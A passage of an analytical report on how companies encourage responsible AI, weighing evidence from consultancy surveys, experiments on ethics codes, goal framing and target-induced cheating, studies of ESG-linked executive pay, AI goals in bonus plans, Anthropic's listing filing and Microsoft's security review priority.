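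McKinsey also scored each organisation's "maturity" in responsible AI from 1 to 4, and the average rose from 2.0 to 2.3. Organisations that gave responsibility to a specialist AI governance role or to an audit and ethics team averaged 2.6, while those with nobody clearly in charge averaged 1.8. McKinsey treats this as evidence for clear ownership, but governance is one of the five things the score measures, so having an owner may raise the score almost by definition. McKinsey also found that the biggest spenders on responsible AI were more likely to profit substantially from AI, and calls such spending "a key enabler" of value. This link could also arise because large, successful companies can afford to spend more on both AI and responsible AI. McKinsey has an interest in the conclusion because it advises companies on AI.

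Two other consultancies, EY and PwC, have published similar findings. In EY's survey, companies that monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to see improvements in revenue growth (Insurance Journal, 2025). PwC (2025) found that 78% of respondents at its "strategic" stage of responsible AI rated their companies very effective at defining and communicating priorities, compared with 35% at the "training" stage. These groups contained only 86 and 65 people. PwC's result is also weak evidence of what happens to products, since engineers may ignore priorities that their company communicates well.

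### Plans and working safeguards

In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, tried to separate what organisations planned from what they had done. They surveyed 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. Only top executives could answer, and they excluded companies with annual revenue below roughly $500 million.

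Reuel and colleagues gave each company two scores out of 100. The organisational score measured its governance, processes and plans. The operational score was the percentage of relevant safeguards, such as bias mitigation or adversarial testing, that the company had fully put into practice. The operational score is a stricter test than asking whether a company has a policy, and the researchers found a gap between planning and execution.

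The method could still make companies look more responsible than they are. The same executive reported both the plans and the safeguards, and may never have seen an engineer run a bias test. The researchers also asked only about safeguards for risks that the executive had identified as relevant, so a company that had never considered discrimination lost no points for failing to test for it.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), sponsored by Australia's National AI Centre, found a similar gap in a survey of 418 people who made decisions about AI in their organisations. Fifth Quadrant's press release for the index, *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025), reports that only 23% had fully implemented human oversight and that many overestimated their capabilities. Such overestimates are a reason to treat the favourable answers in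 the consultancies' surveys with caution, since those too depend on what managers believe about their own companies.

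## Experiments on ethics codes, training and targets

Experiments can test causal effects that surveys leave uncertain, but only two of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed were controlled experiments. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from research on software engineering and the psychology of goals.

### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

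Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half of them, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, most of them based on dilemmas that developers had posted online, and chose one of two actions or "unsure".

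The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any scenario, for students or professionals. They also tracked whether the students had looked at the code, and excluding the two who had barely looked at it didn't change the result.

In some scenarios, the code could do little to improve decisions because most participants chose the ethical option without it. In one, a developer could either download company data to a personal drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Among participants who hadn't seen the code, 88% chose to stay late, compared with 87% of those who had. But another scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less during official tests. The published counts imply that 40% of the professionals would have written such software: 21 of the 49 who had seen the code, and 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

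The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. If the professionals split evenly on a choice, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 19 percentage points. If the code changed the minds of one in ten developers, the effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague ethical statement rather than with no statement at all.

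Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, cite this experiment as evidence that responsible AI guidelines don't influence developers. It is weaker evidence than they suggest. The ACM code covers computing in general, and participants read it once, on behalf of an imaginary employer, before reporting what they would do. None of them had to persuade a product manager, which is when a written rule might be most useful. Among studies of simulated decisions in other fields, McNamara and colleagues list six that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no significant effect.

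Enforcement may explain some of the disagreement. *Bad apples, bad cases, and bad barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), a meta-analysis of research on unethical decisions at work, found that having a code made no detectable difference, while stronger enforcement was associated with fewer unethical choices. This is a correlation, and companies that enforce their codes probably discourage misconduct in other ways too. Still, it is a reason to expect a launch review that can stop a product to do more than written principles alone.

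### Changing the company's stated goal

A company's stated goals also influence its staff. UNSW Business School's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation* describes four experiments by Sam Kirshner and Jessica Lawson, with over 400 participants in total. Participants read scenarios in which a firm had to trade off an AI system's performance against values such as fairness and explainability.

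Kirshner and Lawson varied the goal of the firm, an online marketing and retail business. In one version, the firm was "striving to be a leader and one of the largest firms" in its field. In the other, it was "maintaining its position as a well-regarded firm". Psychologists call goals about making gains promotion-focused and goals about avoiding losses prevention-focused.

Participants who read the promotion-focused goal were more willing to compromise on responsible AI and thought it less important for the firm's AI to be inclusive and avoid unfair discrimination. Those who read the prevention-focused goal were more inclined to delay a system while the firm dealt with ethical problems. Kirshner and Lawson's explanation is that cutting corners feels uncomfortably inconsistent when people are trying to minimise risk, and less so when they are pursuing growth.

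A few words made a difference even though nobody's pay depended on the choice. However, "well-regarded" also reminds people of the firm's reputation, which might make them more careful whether or not they are trying to avoid losses. UNSW Business School describes the results as showing what organisations do, although the participants were individuals judging imaginary firms. It gives no effect sizes, so readers can't compare the effect of a goal's wording with that of a real bonus.

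Kirshner and Lawson recommend prevention-focused goals for the units that develop AI. The hiring company's objective, to become the first tool recruiters open in the morning, is promotion-focused. Rewriting it would be easy, but would probably achieve little if managers kept judging the team by its number of weekly users.

McHugh, Duane and Aamodt (2026), in *AI, Uncertainty and Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior (UPOB)*, asked 201 people about three scenarios. In one, which is very like the hiring company's situation, a start-up skips tests on diverse data to meet its launch date, and its hiring tool turns out to favour candidates who resemble the developers. Across the three scenarios, 35% of respondents supported at least one of six unethical decisions. Support was 18.2% higher for decisions whose harm was uncertain than for those whose harm was certain.

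But the decisions differed in more than uncertainty. In the hiring scenario, the "uncertain" decision was to cut testing short, and the "certain" one was to suppress evidence of bias. Many people consider a cover-up worse than haste, whatever the odds of harm. McHugh and colleagues also call their respondents technology professionals, although their recruitment criteria required only that people had a job and used technology more than once a day. They didn't vary the company's goals, so their survey can't show how much the deadline affected people's answers.

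### How staff learn about responsible AI

Courses are the most common way for companies to explain their principles to staff. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 people who created courses or other learning material, at 16 organisations, for *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*. Some practitioners had to take a course, but many largely taught themselves. They searched internal websites, read books about algorithmic bias and followed researchers on social media. They could find only what they knew to search for, and at one company even the name of the subject had changed over the years.

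The material mostly covered technical methods and company procedures. Learners calculated a model's error rates for different groups, tried to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot, or practised filling in the forms for an internal review. Teachers can check an error rate calculation much more easily than they can test whether someone would notice an unfamiliar harm or object to it. They also struggled to show people how to raise a concern with their manager, which many staff in earlier interview studies had found harder than spotting the problem.

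Many teachers preferred small live classes, particularly for social questions, but their employers wanted short courses that large numbers of people could take alone. One teacher designed an exercise to last 45 minutes to an hour, and another described a five-minute video. Learners often wanted something quick too. They asked what exactly the company's review required of them, but teachers worried that telling them would encourage box-ticking.

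When teachers couldn't test a skill numerically, they relied on anecdotes and learners' testimonials. These can show that people enjoyed a course, but not whether anyone later delayed a release because of it. One teacher said a colleague had found employees who said they had heard of the company's AI principles but couldn't name any. A company report could still have counted all of them as having completed the training.

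### Stories about a person's own project

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied people who would be unlikely to look for such a course. They first spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. Its governance team provided templates and coaching, but the data scientists mostly ignored them. One team filled in its templates after the work was finished, to show clients that it had complied. One data scientist, asked by the researchers about possible concerns, immediately said that the project had none.

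The researchers suspected that staff had heard so much about biased policing and hiring software that they no longer connected such stories with their own work. So they used a language model to write "sticky stories" about harms that a person's own project might cause. The stories had to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one, maintenance software postpones repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until a disabled employee is trapped for hours.

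McNamara and colleagues noticed that a vivid example might influence developers. After the main questions, they asked whether participants recognised any news stories in the scenarios. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

Nahar and colleagues tested their stories on 29 practitioners. They advertised the study as being about machine-learning evaluation rather than ethics, to avoid attracting only people already keen on ethics. Each participant completed two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment form for their own project, the first without any stories. For the second part, the researchers randomly gave each participant either two ordinary AI-written stories or two sticky stories of similar length.

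| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first part, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second part, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the second part | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The people who read sticky stories spent twice as long on the second part and found over four times as many new categories of harm. Everyone did the part without stories first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change between a person's two attempts, but not the difference between the two groups. That difference remained large after the researchers adjusted for how long people had spent on the first part.

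The count of new categories probably overstates the benefit of the sticky stories. The researchers used the same published classification of harms to generate the stories and to sort participants' answers, so someone who read about an unfamiliar kind of harm could add a new category just by repeating it. The extra time is stronger evidence, but participants may have spent longer on the form because they were confused or because a researcher was listening to them think aloud.

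Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories generally described concrete changes, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. The three who had read ordinary stories reported vague intentions, future plans or no change. This is very weak evidence about later behaviour, because people who had made changes had more reason to reply and nobody checked their accounts.

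Even if the stories have a lasting effect, they address only one cause of inaction. They may help a data scientist who hasn't noticed a problem, but not someone who has noticed it and lacks the power to act. Many of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed lacked that power.

### Targets and false reports

A company can set a target to get staff to act on what they have learned, but a target also gives them a reason to claim success. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested this with 154 undergraduates. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make words from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do its best and gave two others a goal of nine words per round. Students in one of those two groups could also earn $2 each time they reached the goal. The researchers chose nine words as a difficult goal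 because only about the top tenth of people in a trial had done that well.

The students then checked their own words, with dictionaries available, and reported for each round whether they had made at least nine. They put their worksheets and reports in separate sealed boxes, and those in the paid group took their earnings from an envelope. Lying seemed impossible to detect, but each student's worksheet ended with a different set of letters, which let the researchers match the two documents without learning anyone's name.

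| Instruction | Students who overstated at least once | False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words | Average valid words per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 4 of 27 (15%) | 5.46 |
| Make nine words | 22.7% | 10 of 29 (34%) | 5.83 |
| Make nine words, with pay | 30.2% | 16 of 33 (48%) | 6.17 |

Some of these false claims were probably honest mistakes, but carelessness would have produced errors in both directions, and students with a goal overstated their results more often than they understated them. The goals didn't increase the number of valid words by a statistically significant amount. Schweitzer and colleagues attribute this partly to the one-minute limit, which left people no chance to work longer.

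The evidence is stronger for paid goals than for unpaid ones. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and found that the difference between 10.5% and 22.7% was just significant (p = 0.048). A conventional two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10, which most researchers would not call significant. The difference between paid and unpaid goals was not significant on either test.

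The students lied mostly when they had nearly succeeded. Those who overstated their word count in some rounds and admitted missing the target in others averaged 7.5 valid words when they lied and 5.0 when they were honest. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that small lies are easier to justify and that near misses are more painful to admit. A fairness test with a pass mark of 0.80 could create the same temptation. Engineers whose tool scores 0.79 may find it easy to believe that it really passed, whereas at 0.60 they would have to invent a result.

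The students also seemed to want a record that justified taking the money. Only one took payment for a round they had admitted missing, and it was one dollar. In a company, this might mean that people who would never openly break a rule are still willing to adjust the figures that show whether they followed it.

Schweitzer and colleagues made the reports anonymous, and they caution that targets may not increase misconduct much where other people can see the results. If a separate reviewer tested the hiring tool's fairness, the engineers would have fewer opportunities to misreport their score.

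### The dispute over goal setting

Two of the same researchers, Ordóñez and Schweitzer, argued with colleagues in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) that managers over-prescribe goals and overlook their systematic side effects. The goal-setting researchers Locke and Latham replied in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009). They objected that the critics relied largely on anecdotes, and asked of the experiment on cheating, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?"

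Their opponents, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), quoted that question in a further reply, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*. They conceded that the finding was not typical, but argued that most goal-setting experiments gave participants no opportunity to cheat. This is a good answer, because hundreds of studies in which nobody could cheat can't show that cheating is rare. Those studies can't show that it is common either, and the critics accepted that only further research could settle the question.

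The critics' business examples are less convincing. In 2002, General Motors had 28.2% of the American market for cars and light trucks, and its executives wore badges reading 29 to remind everyone of their target. The company then offered interest-free loans that lost money on each vehicle, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2009. But the bankruptcy could have had many causes, and a badly chosen target is a different problem from dishonesty.

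The two sides disagreed more about how much evidence of harm should worry a manager than about whether goals could do harm. Ordóñez and colleagues compared goals to a powerful drug and thought early reports of side effects justified caution. Locke and Latham said they had been among the first to warn practitioners of possible dangers. The subtitle of their second reply, *Science and Ethics* (Latham and Locke, 2009), raises the question of what should count as evidence against using goals at all.

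Later research supports the critics' narrower claim that demanding goals can increase cheating. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes an experiment in which 159 undergraduates performed tasks for money, and more of them cheated when goals were high. In *Immoral goals*, Ordóñez and Welsh (2015) review similar findings, while acknowledging that hundreds of studies show goals improving performance. But Ordóñez also co-wrote the 2004 study and both of the critics' articles, so confirmation from unconnected researchers would be more persuasive.

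Findings on students' cheating are less consistent. *Elucidating the associations between achievement goals and academic dishonesty* combines 33 studies with 19,787 participants. Students who wanted to master a subject tended to be more honest. Those who wanted to demonstrate their competence showed signs of more dishonesty in studies that measured behaviour or intentions, but not in studies that used students' own reports of past cheating. Most of the studies were correlational, and they mainly examined students' personal aims, which may affect honesty differently from targets that a manager imposes.

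The effect may also depend on the type of goal. In *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019) used laboratory and field studies to compare outcome goals, where people aim for a specific result, with learning goals, where they aim to find better ways of doing a task. Learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, while harder outcome goals increased it. Welsh and colleagues attribute the difference to people's prevention focus, the same concern with avoiding losses that Kirshner and Lawson tried to encourage.

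A learning goal for the hiring team might be to discover three ways its tool misjudges qualified women. The engineers would have no score to adjust or near miss to hide. But they could meet this goal and still release the tool unchanged, so the company would also need a rule about what they must fix before launch.

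## Statistical studies of executive pay tied to social and AI goals

Chief executives can earn hundreds of thousands of dollars for meeting social goals, compared with at most $14 for students in the paid group of the cheating experiment. Public companies in the United States must explain executive pay in a proxy statement sent to shareholders before the annual vote. Researchers have used these statements to study pay tied to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, such as cutting emissions, preventing injuries or hiring a more diverse workforce. Very few companies had tied executive pay to AI goals by 2026, so most of the evidence concerns these older goals.

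### How a bonus plan turns a goal into money

The chief executive of a large US company usually gets a salary, an annual cash bonus and a long-term award of shares. In *ESG Overperformance?*, Badawi and Bartlett (2024) studied companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. On average, the salary made up 10% of a chief executive's target pay, the bonus 18% and the shares 72%.

A committee of directors chooses the goals for the bonus and gives each one a weight. The plan also sets a threshold below which it pays nothing, a target that earns the full amount, and a maximum beyond which better performance earns no more.

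Suppose a chief executive has target pay of $10 million, split in the average way, so the bonus is worth $1.8 million and the shares $7.2 million. ESG goals make up 15% of the bonus, also about average, or $270,000. Half of this depends on emissions and half on diversity. The executive exactly meets the emissions target, earning $135,000, and beats the diversity target by enough to earn 150% of the other half, or $202,500, for a total of $337,500. A 5% rise in the share price would add $360,000 to the shares' value.

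ESG goals in the annual bonus affected an average of 2.5% of the chief executive's pay at companies that disclosed enough to calculate the share. In information technology the figure was 1.2%, the lowest of any industry. Only 48 of the 500 companies put ESG goals into the long-term award, where they affected about 7% of pay. In the two-task model, weights this small may have no effect.

Directors often have a good deal of discretion over the result. Some score the executive's performance as a whole, and others use a "modifier", which might raise or lower the entire bonus by up to 10%. For the 2022 financial year, Microsoft's board based 10% of a $7.5 million target bonus for its chief executive, Satya Nadella, on culture, diversity and sustainability. It decided that Nadella had greatly exceeded its expectations and paid 165% of that part, about $1.24 million. The board cited growth in the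 shares of Asian, Hispanic and Black employees, though none had grown by more than one percentage point. A year later it paid 110%, partly for carrying out layoffs with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees". (Microsoft has since linked executives' pay to security as well.)

### What happens after companies adopt such pay

The most favourable evidence comes from Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019), in *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria*. They collected 4,533 annual observations of S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013. Over that period, the share of companies that tied executive pay to social or environmental goals rose from 12% to 37%. They compared each company before and after it adopted such pay, allowing for changes that affected all companies in a given year and for differences in size, profitability and the rest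 of the pay package.

After companies tied executive pay to social goals, their toxic emissions fell by 8.7% and their scores on an index of social and environmental initiatives rose by about 5%. The share of their patents covering environmental technology rose by 2.8 percentage points, and their market value relative to their assets rose by 3.1%. The emissions figure is rough because most companies in the sample had little or no toxic pollution on the scale the researchers used.

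The wording of the goals seemed to matter. Emissions fell where the pay terms specifically covered the environment or local communities, but the fall was too small to distinguish from zero where the terms covered employees and customers or didn't specify any group. Effects were also larger where more of total pay was tied to social goals. If wording matters in the same way for AI goals, a bonus for "leadership in responsible AI" would probably achieve less than one for reducing a particular kind of error.

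Flammer and colleagues argue that the goals direct executives' attention to groups they would otherwise neglect, which may explain how such small amounts of money could have an effect. The psychologists' explanation of why goals can work without a bonus is similar.

Companies choose whether to adopt such pay, so its effect is hard to isolate. Suppose an electricity company has decided to close a coal plant in two years. Its directors know that emissions will fall, so they add an emissions target to the chief executive's bonus. Emissions then drop by 9%, and the executive receives the bonus. A researcher who compared the company before and after would attribute the drop to the bonus, although the closure would have reduced emissions anyway. A new chief executive, a stricter regulator or a shareholder campaign could cause the same error by changing both the pay plan and the company's conduct.

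Flammer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using changes in the law. Texas in 2006 and Nebraska in 2007 explicitly allowed directors to consider the interests of people other than shareholders, and companies incorporated there became 14.4% more likely to adopt social goals in pay. The companies hadn't chosen these changes, so the researchers used them to estimate the effect of the pay goals themselves. The results were almost the same as before, including the 8.7% fall in emissions, which is surprising given how few companies the second set of estimates depends on.

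The method also assumes that the laws affected companies' conduct only through executive pay. But a law that lets directors consider local communities might lead them to cut pollution regardless of the bonus plan. Flammer and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their index of social initiatives, and it seems to apply to emissions too.

A larger study, *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2022), covers 4,395 companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020. Companies that tied executive pay to ESG performance also improved on key ESG outcomes. *Executive Compensation and ESG Performance*, a summary of the study, argues that such pay is not mainly for show. *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review of research on climate goals and pay, reports that emissions fell at companies that linked pay to climate objectives.

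But Cohen and colleagues also found that ESG pay was associated with engagement, voting and trading by institutional investors such as pension funds. Investors who press a company to change its pay plan may also press it directly to cut emissions, so investor pressure could explain both the pay goals and the lower emissions.

Flammer and colleagues found that companies became more valuable after tying executive pay to social goals and, about three years later, more profitable, but Cohen and colleagues found no improvement in financial performance. The sample in the Cohen study covers more countries and mostly later years, when many more companies used such pay. The results may differ because the first companies to adopt it had the most to gain, or because something else caused the financial improvement in the earlier study.

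### Targets that executives rarely miss

Badawi and Bartlett studied how often executives achieved their goals. They and their research assistants read the 2023 season's proxy statements for all 500 companies in the index, and used an AI model to check for anything they had missed. They found ESG goals in 315 companies' pay plans, nearly always in the annual bonus. They could classify annual bonus results for 247 companies on ESG targets and 479 on financial targets.

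| Result for the annual bonus | ESG targets | Financial targets |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded every target | 188 (76%) | 212 (44%) |
| Missed some targets | 53 (21%) | 160 (33%) |
| Missed every target | 6 (2%) | 107 (22%) |

Badawi and Bartlett compared the results with ESG scores from three rating agencies to find out whether executives were unusually good at meeting social goals or the goals were easy. Companies that met all their ESG targets didn't have better scores than the others, before or afterwards. More of their shareholders voted against execut
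pay, which wasn't true of companies that met all their financial targets. Badawi and Bartlett conclude that weak oversight by directors is the more likely explanation.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Conventional measures of weak governance, such as how entrenched the chief executive is, were not meaningfully associated with meeting the targets. Some shareholders may have voted against the pay because they disapproved of ESG goals altogether. Badawi and Bartlett also accept that the agencies' scores may be poor measures of what companies do. A company also has more control over whom it hires than over a recession, so it could meet its diversity targets more reliably than its profit targets even if it didn't set the diversity targets low.

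Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, over a third missed one for worker safety, usually based on the injury rate that companies report to the US safety regulator. That rate has a standard definition and outsiders can check it, so directors have much less room to be generous than when they judge whether an executive has improved the company's culture. Few measures of harm from AI are as well standardised, so a board that wanted a demanding AI safety target would have trouble finding a suitable measure.

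Outsiders often can't tell how demanding a target was. Bebchuk and Tallarita examined 97 of the largest US companies in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022). Slightly more than half had ESG metrics in their chief executives' pay for 2020, according to Conversable Economist's *Qualms about linking executive pay to social goals* (2023). Bebchuk and Tallarita found that virtually none of these companies disclosed enough for outsiders to assess the goals. US rules let a company withhold a target if publishing it would help competitors. The chip maker AMD did this for its strategic goals, and told shareholders that its directors had considered each one "challenging, yet reasonably achievable".

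Bebchuk and Tallarita further object that each metric covers a narrow part of one group's welfare, so executives who concentrate on it may neglect other groups, or other needs of the same group. This objection would apply even if everyone could check whether the target had been met. They also warn that an executive with two sets of goals can excuse poor results on one by pointing to the other. They studied data on how companies design these plans, and did not test whether anyone suffered as a result.

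Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* (2024) found that large companies, particularly in finance, often list many ESG metrics, most of them discretionary, without giving them meaningful weight. Pay also varied less for executives whose pay depended more on ESG. The ESG goals may have been easier to meet, but pay would also vary less if social results changed less from year to year than profits did.

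These findings conflict less with the favourable studies than they appear to. Flammer and colleagues, like Cohen and colleagues, examined what changed when companies adopted social goals, while Badawi and Bartlett compared companies that met their goals with companies that missed them. A company can improve after setting a target it was nearly certain to meet. The favourable results are also clearest for emissions, which companies can measure in tonnes, whereas Badawi and Bartlett's targets ranged from injury rates to respect for colleagues.

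Such pay may have become less popular since then. By 2024 some companies were dropping diversity targets from their bonus plans under pressure from conservatives. In slides for a June 2025 conference, Badawi and Bartlett (2025) wrote that ESG pay "is (was?) pervasive" among large US firms. Albuquerque (2025), who discussed their paper there, saw the paper as evidence that companies should have to disclose more about their targets.

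### What AI goals reward

Pearl Meyer, a consultancy that advises boards on executive pay, looked for AI goals in about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026. *AI in Incentive Plans* (Haggerty) reported such goals at 58 companies, or about 2%. *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy* (Cockle and Haggerty, 2026), published in August, reported a later count of 65.

| How AI enters the plan | First count (58) | Later count (65) | Usual emphasis, according to the later count |
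|---|---|---|---|
| As a separate metric | 12% | 14% | Adoption, use, deployment or performance |
| Within a broader goal | 60% | 57% | Deployment, transformation, efficiency, workforce readiness or governance |
| In a judgement of the individual executive | 28% | 29% | Leadership, adoption, innovation, implementation or responsible use |

The separate metrics are the easiest for outsiders to examine. Seven companies had them in the first count and nine in the later one. These metrics don't usually emphasize governance or responsible use, which appear only where AI is part of a broader goal or where directors judge an executive individually. The goals that concern harm therefore leave directors the most discretion.

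Pearl Meyer doesn't publish a separate figure for responsible use. Haggerty concludes that most of the 58 companies reward adopting AI, building AI skills and transforming the business. Haggerty also describes goals at seven of these companies, without naming them, and three of the seven include AI governance. A life sciences company combines it with training and adoption, a financial company combines it with adoption and deployment, and the third gives an executive personal goals that cover using AI, writing guidelines and managing the risks. So at least three of about 2,500 companies reward some work on AI governance, all of them alongside greater use of AI, and the true number could be several times higher. Governance can also mean protecting the company's own data, which does little for job applicants whom AI software wrongly rejects.

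Most of the companies in these counts probably use AI rather than develop it. Cockle and Haggerty describe firms that apply AI to their own operations as an important source of formal AI goals. They warn that a company can install AI tools that hardly anyone uses, and they expect boards to move from rewarding adoption to rewarding measurable results. But the results they mean are productivity, lower costs and revenue, so a plan could switch from measuring activity to measuring outcomes and still contain nothing about harm.

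Pearl Meyer has a commercial interest in persuading boards that AI incentives need expert attention, but its advice is fairly restrained. It tells boards not to add an AI metric just because the subject is popular, and to check first whether financial goals already reward the same results. Its counts come from public filings, so another researcher could repeat them.

A few companies have replaced social goals with AI goals in their bonus plans. Ralph Lauren announced in June 2025 that AI measures would replace citizenship and sustainability measures as the modifier in its executive bonus plan for the 2026 financial year, according to Batish and Gordon's *AI as a Performance Metric*, an analysis by the pay data firm Equilar. The new measures were meant to improve executives' AI literacy and their ability to use the technology. Haggerty describes an industrial company that replaced an ESG component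 with a metric for AI adoption and use, worth roughly 5% of the annual bonus. Two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they show that AI can compete with social goals for the small part of a bonus that isn't tied to financial results.

The other examples from Batish and Gordon are also about growth and efficiency. The chip maker Qorvo based 20% of its long-term plan on exploring and deploying AI tools to raise productivity. Juniper Networks based 10% of its annual bonus on winning business from AI, and Recursion Pharmaceuticals based about 17% on leading an AI "revolution" in drug research. Companies give similar weights to all their ESG goals combined.

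### Executive pay at Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its plans for a stock market listing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company on the cover as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. One might expect a company with that purpose to reward its executives for safety.

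Reports on the filing mention no such reward. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $18 million for 2025 and Daniela Amodei, the president, received $16.4 million. Most of this pay was in shares and options. In July 2026 the company doubled both salaries, to $1.4 million each. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that each also received about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units in 2026. The stock units turn into shares in quarterly instalments after the listing if the executive stays at the company.

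Gerut and Stanciuc therefore describe the conditions as continued employment and the listing itself, and neither mentions a safety target. This is reasonable evidence that safety isn't a prominent condition of the founders' pay, but it could still be a minor one, or the board could consider safety when deciding how much to award. The terms may also change before the listing, and Anthropic had already filed a second amendment by 10 November.

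Even a generous safety bonus would be small beside what the founders already own. Gerut estimates that each of the seven co-founders' stakes would be worth about $21 billion to $30 billion if the market valued the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. A 1% change in a $21 billion stake is $210 million, or 150 times the Amodeis' annual salary. An accident that destroyed customers' trust could cost the founders far more than any lost bonus, but a competitor's earlier launch could also cost them a lot. All seven have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, so they would personally gain less from a higher share price. However, the pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders may still want a higher share price so that they have more to give.

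Gerut contrasts these terms with those at SpaceX, which also develops AI. Before its own listing in June 2026, SpaceX gave Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, both tied to the company's market value. One also requires a human colony on Mars and the other requires data centres in space, which suggests that boards can attach unusual non-financial conditions to very large awards if they choose to.

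Anthropic relies more on who controls the company. A trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to keep strong bonuses away from hard-to-measure work. But the trustees don't run the company day to day, and even a board they chose would depend on much more junior staff to notice a problem and delay a release. Executive pay tables can't show whether those employees would be rewarded for doing so.

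## Companies that changed what employees are reviewed on

In August 2024, Microsoft added a security goal to every employee's performance review. It had tied part of its top executives' pay to security a few months earlier. Security differs from fairness and AI safety in important ways, but this is the best documented attempt by a large AI company to hold every employee responsible for preventing harm.

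### Why Microsoft changed its reviews

The change followed two serious breaches. In May and June 2023, a hacking group believed to be Chinese broke into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of more than 500 people and 22 organisations, including senior US officials. In January 2024, Microsoft revealed that Russian state hackers had broken into its own systems and read executives' email. It later admitted they had also reached some of its source code.

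The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, reported on the first breach in April 2024. It called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", according to GeekWire, and wanted the chief executive and directors to oversee reforms themselves and all senior leaders to be accountable for them. The panel's criticism of the culture, as well as of particular technical faults, gave Microsoft a reason for changing how it reviewed staff as well as fixing its software.

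Microsoft launched a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024. In *Security above all else*, Microsoft promised to base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress towards security "plans and milestones". It would also consider security when hiring and measure compliance with new security standards as objectives and key results (OKRs). Senior leaders would review progress every week. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority, such as releasing a new feature.

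### What employees had to show

Microsoft employees go through a review process called Connect two or three times a year. On 5 August 2024, Kathleen Hogan, the chief people officer, told staff that they would all have a "Security Core Priority" starting with their next Connect. One part of it was the same for everyone, and in an optional second part employees could describe how they would apply it to their own job. They had to discuss their progress and impact with their manager.

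Microsoft's review form included the question "What impact did your actions have in contributing to a more secure Microsoft?" and required employees to write what they planned to do next, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*, a copy of a report by Tom Warren of The Verge. An engineer could describe a flaw they had fixed, but a recruiter might have little to offer beyond finishing the training and reporting a few suspicious emails. Hardly anyone can show that a breach would have happened without them, so most honest answers probably described what people had done rather than its impact.

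Hogan said the priority was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise". Whether that was true depended partly on what managers did with employees' answers. Reviews affect bonuses at Microsoft, but the company didn't tell GeekWire how much security could affect pay. Verdict reported that employees who weren't proactive about security could miss promotions and pay rises. Neither report includes the weight given to security in reviews, which in the two-task model determines whether an indifferent engineer responds at all.

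### How much security was worth to the chief executive

Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement gives the weight of security in the bonus of its chief executive, Satya Nadella. The statement covers the financial year that ended in June 2025, the first in which security had its own category in executives' bonuses. To make room for it, the board merged two older categories, one for products and strategy and the other for customers and stakeholders.

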